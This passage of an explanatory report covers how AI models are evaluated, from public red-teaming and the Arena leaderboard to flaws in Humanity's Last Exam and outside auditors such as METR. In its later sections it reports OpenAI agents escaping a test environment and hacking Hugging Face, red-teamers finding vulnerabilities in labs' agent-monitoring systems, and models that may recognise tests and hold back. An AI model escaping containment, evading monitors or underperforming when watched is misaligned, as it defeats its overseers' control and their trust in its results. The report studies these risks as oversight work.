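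NIST had similar trouble with simpler questions. Four annotators made 964 assessments of whether an application had broken its rules. They answered yes in 185 cases and no in 445. In 111 cases they could not tell, and in the other 223 an earlier answer had already ruled out a verdict. Of the clear answers, 29% were yes, compared with 18% in a later set of 267 judgements that NIST calls calibrated. The two sets may have covered different conversations, but the gap is large enough to show that a count of failures can depend heavily on who judges them.

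All this limits how many testers are worth having. In the invented example, each tester makes about six correct reports, so 500 testers make about 2,980. If judges accepted reports at the DEF CON rate of 42%, there would also be about 4,060 wrong ones, and judging them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 1,200 hours. That is a little over an hour per capability discovered for the first 500 evenly spread testers, but about 30 hours for the next 500, who add only 39 new capabilities. The exact figures mean little, but the judging time per discovery climbs steeply. Long before testers stop finding new capabilities, it may be cheaper to train the existing testers or give them better tools. Experts who write test questions in advance leave less to judge afterwards, but someone has to check the questions.

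### Millions of votes

Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, avoids this labour by making every tester a judge, and works out a score $R$ for each model from the votes. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for ranking competitors from their results against each other. On a chess-style scale, the chance that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

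By 21 August 2026, Arena's main text ranking covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. With that many votes, Arena can measure preferences very precisely. In the ranking for 12–18 October, reprinted in ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), the top ten models scored between 1494 and 1525 points. By Arena's rating formula, the first would beat the tenth about 54% of the time.

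More votes reduce random error but not a shared bias. If a quarter of voters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, another million votes will only measure that preference more precisely. Crowd-workers made a comparable mistake when they ranked translation systems in a different order from professional translators. Some Arena voters are experts, such as a tax lawyer who asks about tax, but their votes count the same as everyone else's. Mehr News reports that in 2026 Arena added a separate measure that checks factual claims in the answers, which is a reasonable remedy for part of the problem.

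Voters make varied requests, which gives the site breadth, but a vote records only which answer the voter preferred. A voter who sees a model do something nobody knew it could do has no way to report it, so someone would have to find it later among millions of conversations.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies also have good reason to aim for a high place on such a famous ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of a model on the site and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

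This can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. After 3,000 votes, chance alone typically moves a model's score about 6 points up or down, so the luckiest of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points above its true level, on average. In *Our Response*, Arena's operators estimate the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say that it disappears as people vote on the released model. They reject the suggestion of a boost of more than 100 points, saying it came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. They also argue that helping a developer choose its best version is useful.

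The operators are probably right that the boost is modest, but the top models are so close together that an extra 11 points would have lifted the tenth model in the October 2026 ranking to third place until enough new votes came in.

Singh and colleagues make a second criticism, which new votes would not fix. Developers whose models appear more often receive more of the public's prompts and votes, and can train on them. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In one experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show how people would vote. That objection is fair, but ArenaHard takes its questions from the site's own users, and practice on such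 requests very likely helps at least a little with similar ones. A model that improved only in this way would rise in the ranking without becoming more capable elsewhere.

The two sides also disagreed about how much of the data went to open models, meaning those whose weights anyone can download. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% and gave 40.9% instead. Most of the difference depends on whether models that publish only their weights count as open. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for those that publish only their weights, a total of 38.6%.

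Several of the critics work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they acknowledge that they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of their models too rarely. Arena points out that it had tested nine of Cohere's unreleased models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, limit private testing and say which models it had removed. Of the 243 models, 205 had quietly disappeared from the comparisons, but only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena agreed to mark retired models but not to publish all private results. It also promised that if a developer had privately tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. In a policy updated that September, LMArena (2025), as the site was then called, said it would publicly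 log all changes of method and release part of its data so that others could check the ranking.

Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Readers of the ranking now have to trust a company that sells evaluations in the industry it ranks.

### The charge of security theatre

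A more basic criticism of public red teaming is that it reassures people without making them safer. Feffer and colleagues found that the organisers of the six exercises they studied disagreed about what red teaming was, what counted as success and what should happen afterwards. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful output, and only one led to a published full set of the attacks, 38,961 in all. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be useful, but say that presenting it as the answer to every worry about AI verges on "security theater". They had in mind the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which mentioned red teaming eight times.

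Kennedy and colleagues, who cite this criticism, agree that red teaming is "not a silver bullet". They defend public exercises by comparing them with testing inside companies, where they see a lack of diversity and a habit of using the company's own list of harms. The Singapore workshops are their best example of a different approach. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unseen until after release, partly because organisations resisted the work or kept to their routines. This gives Kennedy and colleagues some support, although 17 interviews in one country cannot show how common the problem is.

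*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) gives another purpose for public participation, which is to make people aware of how these systems can fail and draw attention to a community's own concerns. An exercise can do this without discovering anything new. The 220 students whom SeedAI flew to DEF CON may have learned a lot about chatbots even if every flaw they found was already known. But an event can teach people without showing that a model is safe, and a government or company that cites it as evidence of safety deserves criticism. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends treating red teaming as one part of a larger testing programme, which would make it harder to rely on a single event.

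Organisers have also changed how they run these events. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the 2024 DEF CON challenge as "less flashy and more procedural". Participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, the developer's summary of what the model should and should not do, as a winner explains in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. They no longer hunted for single prompts that produced bad output. Known flaws earned nothing, which addressed a weakness of the 2023 event, where participants could score with them.

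Organisers could answer more of the criticism by publishing how many people independently reported each problem. Suppose 1,000 accepted reports include 50 problems that only one person reported. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next report has about a 5% chance of describing a new problem, so inviting more people of the same kind would add little. If 600 problems had only one report each, the exercise stopped much too early. The estimate covers only problems that these testers could have noticed, so a group of English speakers might get an estimate close to 0% and still know nothing about how the model behaves in Khmer.

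## Tests written by hundreds of contributors

Judging thousands of free-form reports takes a long time, and the judges often disagree. Organisers can do most of this work in advance by asking outsiders for questions with fixed answers, which a computer can mark for any number of models. The most ambitious attempt is Humanity's Last Exam, the collection of very difficult questions that Sharma and colleagues analysed. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, built it with Scale AI and published it in January 2025, when leading models' scores on popular benchmarks were above 90%, too high to distinguish between them.

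The exam is the best available evidence on whether open contribution works, because its organisers described in some detail how they collected the questions and two outside groups have since checked the answers.

### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed to *Humanity's Last Exam*, most of them professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. Each question had to be original, precise and in English, with one short answer that a computer could check but a quick web search would not find (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Contributors also had to supply a worked solution.

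The submission system immediately put each question to several leading models. A free-text question went forward only if every model got it wrong. The organisers allowed one model to answer a multiple-choice question correctly, since that model might have guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

The questions then went through two rounds of review. In the first, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, the organisers and reviewers chose from the questions that had scored well. Phan and colleagues initially released 3,000 questions.

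Contributors competed for a prize pool of $500,000, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author. Since at most 550 questions could win money, most successful contributors worked for co-authorship. The peer-reviewed version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), appeared in *Nature*.

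After publication, the organisers paid people to report errors until 21 March 2025. They also looked for questions that a web search could answer, by having a person check any question that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) reports that the organisers replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April. Models' scores hardly changed.

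Some contributors wrote far more questions than others. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) reports that Tung Nguyen, who teaches computer science at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the 2,500 questions, the second-highest number. The top two contributors together wrote at least 5.8% of the exam.

### How the filter collects mistakes

The organisers treated a question as hard if the models failed it. But a model also appears to fail when the contributor's answer is wrong, or when the question is so vague that a reasonable answer differs from the expected one. Filtering out questions the models could answer therefore removes most sound questions and keeps nearly all those with wrong answers.

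Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong answer keys and that the models failed all of them. These questions would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 left before expert review, or 27%.

The 5% in this illustration is invented, and the attempts are not all distinct questions, because an author could reword the same question until the models failed. Rewording may have increased the share of faulty questions, since one way to make a model fail is to make the question less clear. But the filter would also have removed some faulty questions because a model made the same mistake as the author.

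The result depends heavily on how good the models are. If a share $\rho$ of the submitted questions have wrong answers, all of these survive, and a share $s$ of the sound questions survive, then the share of wrong answers among the survivors is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)\,s}$$

In the example, 9,500 of the 66,500 sound attempts survive, so $s$ is 14%. The table keeps $\rho$ at 5% and changes only $s$.

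| Sound questions that stump the models | Wrong answers among the survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 14% | 27% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 84% |

As models improve, fewer sound questions stump them, so the same procedure produces a worse set of questions each year, even with equally careful authors. A new exam built this way will need much stricter checking than this one received.

Phan and colleagues describe a light check, in which reviewers did not have to verify a full solution if this would take more than five minutes and could concentrate on whether the question followed the guidelines. Suppose reviewers accepted a fifth of 9,500 sound questions and a tenth of 3,500 faulty ones. The finished exam would then contain 1,900 sound questions and 350 faulty ones, so 16% of its questions would be faulty.

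### What the audits found

FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions when it tried its agent on them. In July 2025 it reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of these questions. One of its examples asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The expected answer was oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect the element would be a solid.

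A paper that contradicts an answer does not prove the answer wrong, because papers contain mistakes too. The figure also cannot be extended to the whole exam. According to EvalScope's *Humanity's-Last-Exam*, biology and medicine make up 11% of the questions and chemistry 7%, while mathematics, where a proof can settle a dispute, makes up 41%.

Before the exam came out, the organisers had asked students from leading American universities to solve samples of the questions in full. When a student objected to an answer, the student, the question's author and the organisers discussed it until they agreed. The organisers then estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. After FutureHouse's audit, the organisers reviewed the biology, chemistry and health questions again and estimated the disagreement at about 18%. With only one reviewer per question, the figure would have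 been 25%, so the number of apparent errors depends partly on how many people review each question.

Phan and colleagues add that some questions rest on contributors' unpublished laboratory findings, so judging them by a literature search would be unfair. That is probably true of some questions, but it also means that hardly anyone else can check those answers. Both sides had an interest in the result, since the organisers were defending their exam and FutureHouse's agent lost marks whenever the official answer was wrong. Even so, by the organisers' own figure, nearly one in five answers in these subjects is disputed, months after they paid the public to find mistakes.

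Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models and so competes on the exam. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several leading models then tried each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the official one. Alibaba's experts made the final decision and passed only 668 questions unchanged.

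In the second stage, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs to the faulty questions, without changing what each question was meant to test. A further group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions and left 689 unresolved.

The other 1,832 questions, or 73%, did not necessarily have wrong answers. Of the 19 kinds of defect that Zhai and colleagues list, ten concern only the worked solution, and one of those is including unnecessary steps. The scores give a better estimate of how many questions had faulty wording or answers. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected exam than on the original, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, they would make up between 18% and 33% of the exam. The range is wide, but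 it includes FutureHouse's 29% and the organisers' 18% and 25%.

Using models to look for errors can introduce new ones. If a model gives the same answer eight times and it differs from the official one, the official answer may well be wrong. But models trained on similar text can share a misconception, which would make a specialist's correct answer look like an error. Changing it to match the models would raise their scores. The experts had the final say, which reduces this risk, provided they did not defer to the models.

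The repairs also reduced the exam's breadth. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on an answer, and set aside questions from fields with weaker standards of proof. An exam made up only of the questions they certified would therefore cover fewer fields properly than the original, which nearly 1,000 people wrote.

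### Scores since 2025

In the first published results, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and OpenAI's o1 8.0%. These scores understate what the models knew, because the organisers had removed the questions that leading models of the time could answer. Another model of the same ability would probably have scored somewhat higher, since it would have failed on different questions. The way the organisers chose the questions therefore explains part of the first rise in scores, but it cannot explain much of the later rise.

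The organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They were nearly right, since Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports a best score of 48.4% by 12 February 2026, from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 53% in June. Its safeguards passed some requests about biology, chemistry and other sensitive subjects to an older model, so the score reflects the product more than the strongest underlying model. In November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

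This last score is not directly comparable with o1's 8%, which o1 achieved without tools. The organisers used the search systems of early 2025 to test whether questions were searchable, and current agents can search for much longer. The questions and answers are also public, so a model may have been trained on them or may find them online. The organisers keep a private set of questions to detect this.

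If 15.4% of the exam's official answers are wrong, as the organisers estimate, a model that answered every question correctly without having seen the official answers would score about 85%. A much higher score would suggest that the model had learned the official answers. According to Live Science, human experts score around 90% in their own fields. That is hard to reconcile with the organisers' estimate, because an expert who disagreed with 15.4% of the answers could not score above 84.6%.

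The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI have since published a smaller successor, HLE-Diamond. They built it by cleaning and refining the original questions with help from research communities, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methods page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. According to the company's *AI Model Evaluations*, 272 of them include an image, about twice the proportion in the original exam. The company now lists the original as a legacy test. The new set is also cheaper to run than the original, which cost about $2,200 for one run with Claude Fable 5.

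Without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% on HLE-Diamond and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 37%, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The site attributes the wide gaps between closed and open models in Artificial Analysis's new index mainly to the index's greater use of private questions. Private questions can't explain the gap on HLE-Diamond, because anyone can download that test. A harder and cleaner set of questions separates strong models that might look similar on an older test.

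### What a broad exam measures once scores are high

The exam covers more than 100 subjects, but most have too few questions to show much about a model's ability in them. Outside mathematics there are about 1,475 questions, or roughly 15 per subject. If a model gets 74% of 15 questions right, the margin of error is about plus or minus 22 percentage points, so a publisher would learn almost nothing about whether the model is reliable on musicology. Subject scores also tend to rise and fall together, so the wide coverage changes the overall ranking of models less than one might expect.

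Individual failures become more informative as they become rarer, but only if somebody checks them. At 74.2%, a model gets about 645 questions wrong. If 15.4% of the official answers are wrong, about 385 of those failures would be due to errors in the exam, and only about 260 would be the model's. A specialist who examined all 645 could find both the remaining gaps in the model's knowledge and the remaining errors in the exam. This is a good use of a broad test near its ceiling, and an average score shows neither.

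The exam is less useful for finding abilities that nobody expected. Contributors tried to write questions that the models could not answer, and the organisers removed those that the models got right. Up to 57,000 attempts ended at that stage, many presumably because a model answered something that a specialist had thought too hard. Someone looking for surprising capabilities would want to read those attempts. The finished exam can reveal such abilities only later, when a new model solves a question that all its predecessors failed.

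A very hard exam also cannot show whether a model is dependable on easy work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, has 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into families of four similar tasks. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

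Much of this drop comes from combining tasks, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get all four of a set of unrelated tasks right only about 89% of the time. The result still matters to anyone who wants a model to do many routine tasks unattended. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers involved interpreting images, and more reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

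### BIG-bench, the earlier model

BIG-bench, a large benchmark published in 2022, recruited contributors openly before Humanity's Last Exam did, and 450 authors at 132 institutions wrote its 204 tasks. Each contributor could design a whole task, including its scoring, whereas contributors to the exam wrote single questions in a fixed format. BIG-bench therefore includes kinds of work that the exam leaves out, and some of its tasks are in languages other than English.

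This freedom made the results harder to interpret. A researcher who saw a sudden jump on one task and steady progress on another had to work out whether the models or the scoring caused the difference, which is how the dispute over emergent abilities began. But Ye and colleagues needed that variety of tasks to study how predictable abilities are.

BIG-bench also shows how quickly a list of things models cannot do goes out of date. In 2022, researchers at Google and Stanford picked 23 tasks on which earlier models had not matched the average human rater. When they prompted newer models with worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, the best one beat the human average on 17 of the 23. The contributors had written good tasks, but the first tests had used prompts that did a poor job of bringing out what models could do.

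### What to pay for and who should check

The exam's organisers offered money and authorship for questions that the models failed. A contributor could qualify by writing an excellent hard question or by making an undetected mistake in the answer. Few contributors would have made mistakes on purpose, but the scheme gave them little reason to keep checking an answer once the models had given a different one.

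GPQA, an earlier set of graduate-level science questions, used a better incentive. Question writers earned bonuses when other specialists answered correctly and when skilled people from different fields, who could use the web, answered incorrectly. A writer whose official answer was wrong would usually lose the bonus for specialists' correct answers, because the specialists would reach a different answer. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%.

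By a rough calculation, this check could cut the share of faulty questions from 27% to under 3%. The calculation assumes that one specialist attempts each of the 13,000 surviving questions without seeing the official answer. It also assumes that the specialist gives that answer on 65% of the sound questions and, by making the same mistake, on 5% of the faulty ones. If the organisers keep only the questions where the answers match, 6,175 sound questions and 175 faulty ones remain.

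The method discards a third of the sound questions, probably including many of the hardest, but more than 6,000 would remain and the exam needed only 2,500. Solving a question takes much longer than a five-minute review, so organisers could save money by choosing the finalists first and paying specialists to solve only those. When the specialist and the author disagree, they can discuss the question, as the exam's organisers did with their samples. A third person should judge the cases they cannot settle, since the organisers' later review shows that a single objector is sometimes wrong.

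Better checking would not widen the range of questions. A closed answer suits a calculation or the name of a chemical, but not a historian's argument, a lawyer's advice or the design of an experiment. This may help explain why mathematics makes up 41% of the exam and the humanities 9%. To cover other kinds of work, organisers have to pay people to mark it or have specialists write criteria for each task, as HealthBench did.

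The exam's contributors came from 50 countries, but they had to write their questions in English, even those about Biblical Hebrew and ancient Palmyrene inscriptions. If a linguist in Phnom Penh had submitted a question about Khmer grammar, a model's answer would show what it knows about Khmer, but not whether it can understand a question asked in Khmer.

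## Outside evaluators: independence, access and secrecy

Outsiders could write questions for Humanity's Last Exam because the models they were trying to defeat were already on sale. Before a release, however, the developer decides who may test a model, for how long, and what they may publish about it. The debate over who should evaluate models is therefore largely about whom developers should have to let in. The main candidates for the role of evaluator are the developers' own staff, government institutes, accredited auditors, and any outsider with the necessary skill.

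### Four candidates

Developers know their models best. Their staff know what went into the training data, can test a model at every stage of training and can keep a dangerous result from spreading. In September 2026 President Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. But when a developer evaluates its own model, the people judging it work for the company that wants to sell it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this "checking their own homework" and think its record in other industries justifies suspicion. Even honest testers can miss flaws that their company has every reason to find. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and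 found several new vulnerabilities.

Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and they can handle secrets about weapons and codes that a state would not want a private firm to hold. A legislature could also require developers to give them access. But governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models, so Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on them entirely. Institutes also answer to politicians. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump's officials had distrusted the private groups best suited to testing AI because of their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to calculate how to do the most good and often favour slowing AI down. An administration with such suspicions could change what its own institute looks for.

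Brundage and colleagues want accredited private auditors to inspect confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, somewhat like the accountants who check a company's books. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation. The main weakness of this arrangement is that the company under audit usually pays the auditor. Several of the proposal's contributors also work for bodies that might do the auditing, such as METR and Apollo Research.

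*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues for admitting any qualified outsider, because a company's safety teams may be too small and too alike to represent its users around the world. Outside researchers had already found weak safeguards in languages with little written material, and ways to remove safeguards through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. They did not need a company to choose them first. However, they could test only what customers could reach, and a company cannot easily tell a researcher who asks for a bomb recipe from a criminal who does.

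The candidates differ in independence and breadth. METR is strict about its funding but narrow in what it tests. Accenture, a consulting firm with clients in many industries, could draw on much wider knowledge, but it also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses, according to NPR. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia to cover more fields, but their audits would look for four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction. An independent consortium running these audits would have no reason to test abilities unrelated to those risks, such as dating medieval manuscripts.

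### The pledges of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR to examine the incident, and CNBC reports that two METR employees and a contractor did the work without payment from OpenAI. They called their investigation "brief". Days after their report appeared, a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a public warning about the technology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with roughly the access of an employee. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same.

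Anthropic first named Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. It announced the METR arrangement on 15 October. METR's staff at Anthropic have company hardware and office space and can use many internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Earlier in the week of the announcement, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish. The final terms were less restrictive, and Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks. It can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover.

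Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, on the same terms as METR, which has the highest level of access.

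The heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed an accord with Trump at the White House on 29 September. It recommends that each company monitor its models, that an internal team check the monitoring, that an outside auditor or evaluator check whether the controls work, and that an independent committee of the board oversee them all. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

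According to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), the companies later agreed that each should have an internal monitoring team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027. The companies also "aim" for the board committee to have met by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

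The accord could improve independence at several large companies. It does little to broaden evaluation, because a company can satisfy it by having one auditor check its controls.

### Laws and bills

NPR reported around the time of the accord that no law yet required developers to use outside evaluators, and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends them. The EU's code of practice for developers goes further and, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), describes situations that call for independent assessment.

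In the United States, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It provides for "independent verification organisations", which the non-profit Fathom devised. Fathom wants the government to license these organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. California's governor signed two related bills in September, one creating a framework for such organisations and the other a state registry of AI auditors. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have also taken steps towards using them.

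Anthropic has circulated its own draft of a federal law, which The Next Web reported in October would not require evaluators to have a licence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much state law. Licensing would stop a company from hiring an obviously unqualified auditor, but if the licence required experience with AI systems, it could also keep out the pharmacists and linguists who would add breadth. Legislators could avoid this by licensing the organisation that leads an audit and letting it choose its own specialists.

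### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to explain what they are looking at. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation.

OpenAI said that the three had more than once broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators.

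The researchers deny sharing confidential information. Korbak says the company told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing. Balesni says he was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang, by contrast, was fired over access to an executive's email, and she says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before.

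The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI was looking for the source of a press leak about the design of its latest model. Investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, the contractor who had worked on METR's investigation, and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies being the source. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

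The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has published no detailed account of what the researchers shared, and the researchers have an interest in defending their own version. But if their former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders, as Korbak and Balesni report, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI would learn less, whether or not the firings were justified. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR except in listed categories, so they at least know what they can safely share.

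OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. Later that month it reported on a pilot in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent three weeks attacking its system for monitoring internal agents. They found new vulnerabilities, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

### What each level of access allows

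An evaluator who uses a model through its public website sees the combined effect of the model and the software the company has put around it. Longpre and colleagues note that when a request gets no answer, an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter blocked the question, the model declined or the interface cut the reply short.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about toxic chemicals, and it answers 20 correctly, answers 15 wrongly and refuses the other 65. The evaluator can conclude only that the model would have answered between 20 and 85 correctly without refusals. If the developer provides a version without safeguards and it gets 50 of the 65 right, the total rises to 70. If further training on chemistry raises the total to 85, that is the relevant figure for judging what a determined thief could do with a stolen copy.

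| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests as any customer can | Success shows an ability, but failure may only show a safeguard |
| Richer query access | Use a version without safeguards, read the model's written reasoning, train it further, repeat tests on a version that does not change | Repeated failure becomes reasonable evidence that the ability is missing |
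| Model internals | Examine and alter the activity inside the network | Sometimes, whether the model recognised a test or held back |
| Documents and staff | Read training records and incident reports, interview employees | Whether the company's claims match what it knows |

Greater access lets an evaluator try more set-ups, but never enough to prove that a model lacks a capability. Access to model internals matters more as models get better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that people are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

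Evaluators can learn things from documents and staff that testing would not reveal. Incident reports, for example, can show what a model did outside of tests.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust. The first level matches the best current practice. The second relies less on the company's statements and covers the whole organisation, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for the leading companies in the near term. Auditors at the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible, so even an auditor working inside the company cannot rule out that it is hiding something.

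Access is also of little use without enough time for testing. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days to test a model called Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, recommends at least 20 for many independent evaluations. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and said so publicly.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

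METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show how the level of access affects what a review produces. In October 2026 it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section covers the danger that models will act against human intentions when the stakes are high. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

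Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also read a confidential document with examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

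Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and did neither. METR changed some wording after Anthropic commented but did not change its conclusions.

METR had far more access for a second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October, it interviewed people at the company and worked with data on training runs, computing power, test results for internal models and forecasts for future ones, according to a German version of METR's summary, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

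METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe from automated research but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

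In these two cases, the evaluators with little access could publish everything, while those with extensive access had to withhold most of the supporting evidence. Two reviews on different subjects cannot establish a general rule, but a similar conflict between access and publication is likely elsewhere. A person familiar with earlier dealings told Reuters that information a company treats as valuable intellectual property is often relevant to assessing risk. Readers can check some of the reasoning in the October review, but they mostly have to trust METR on the November assessment.

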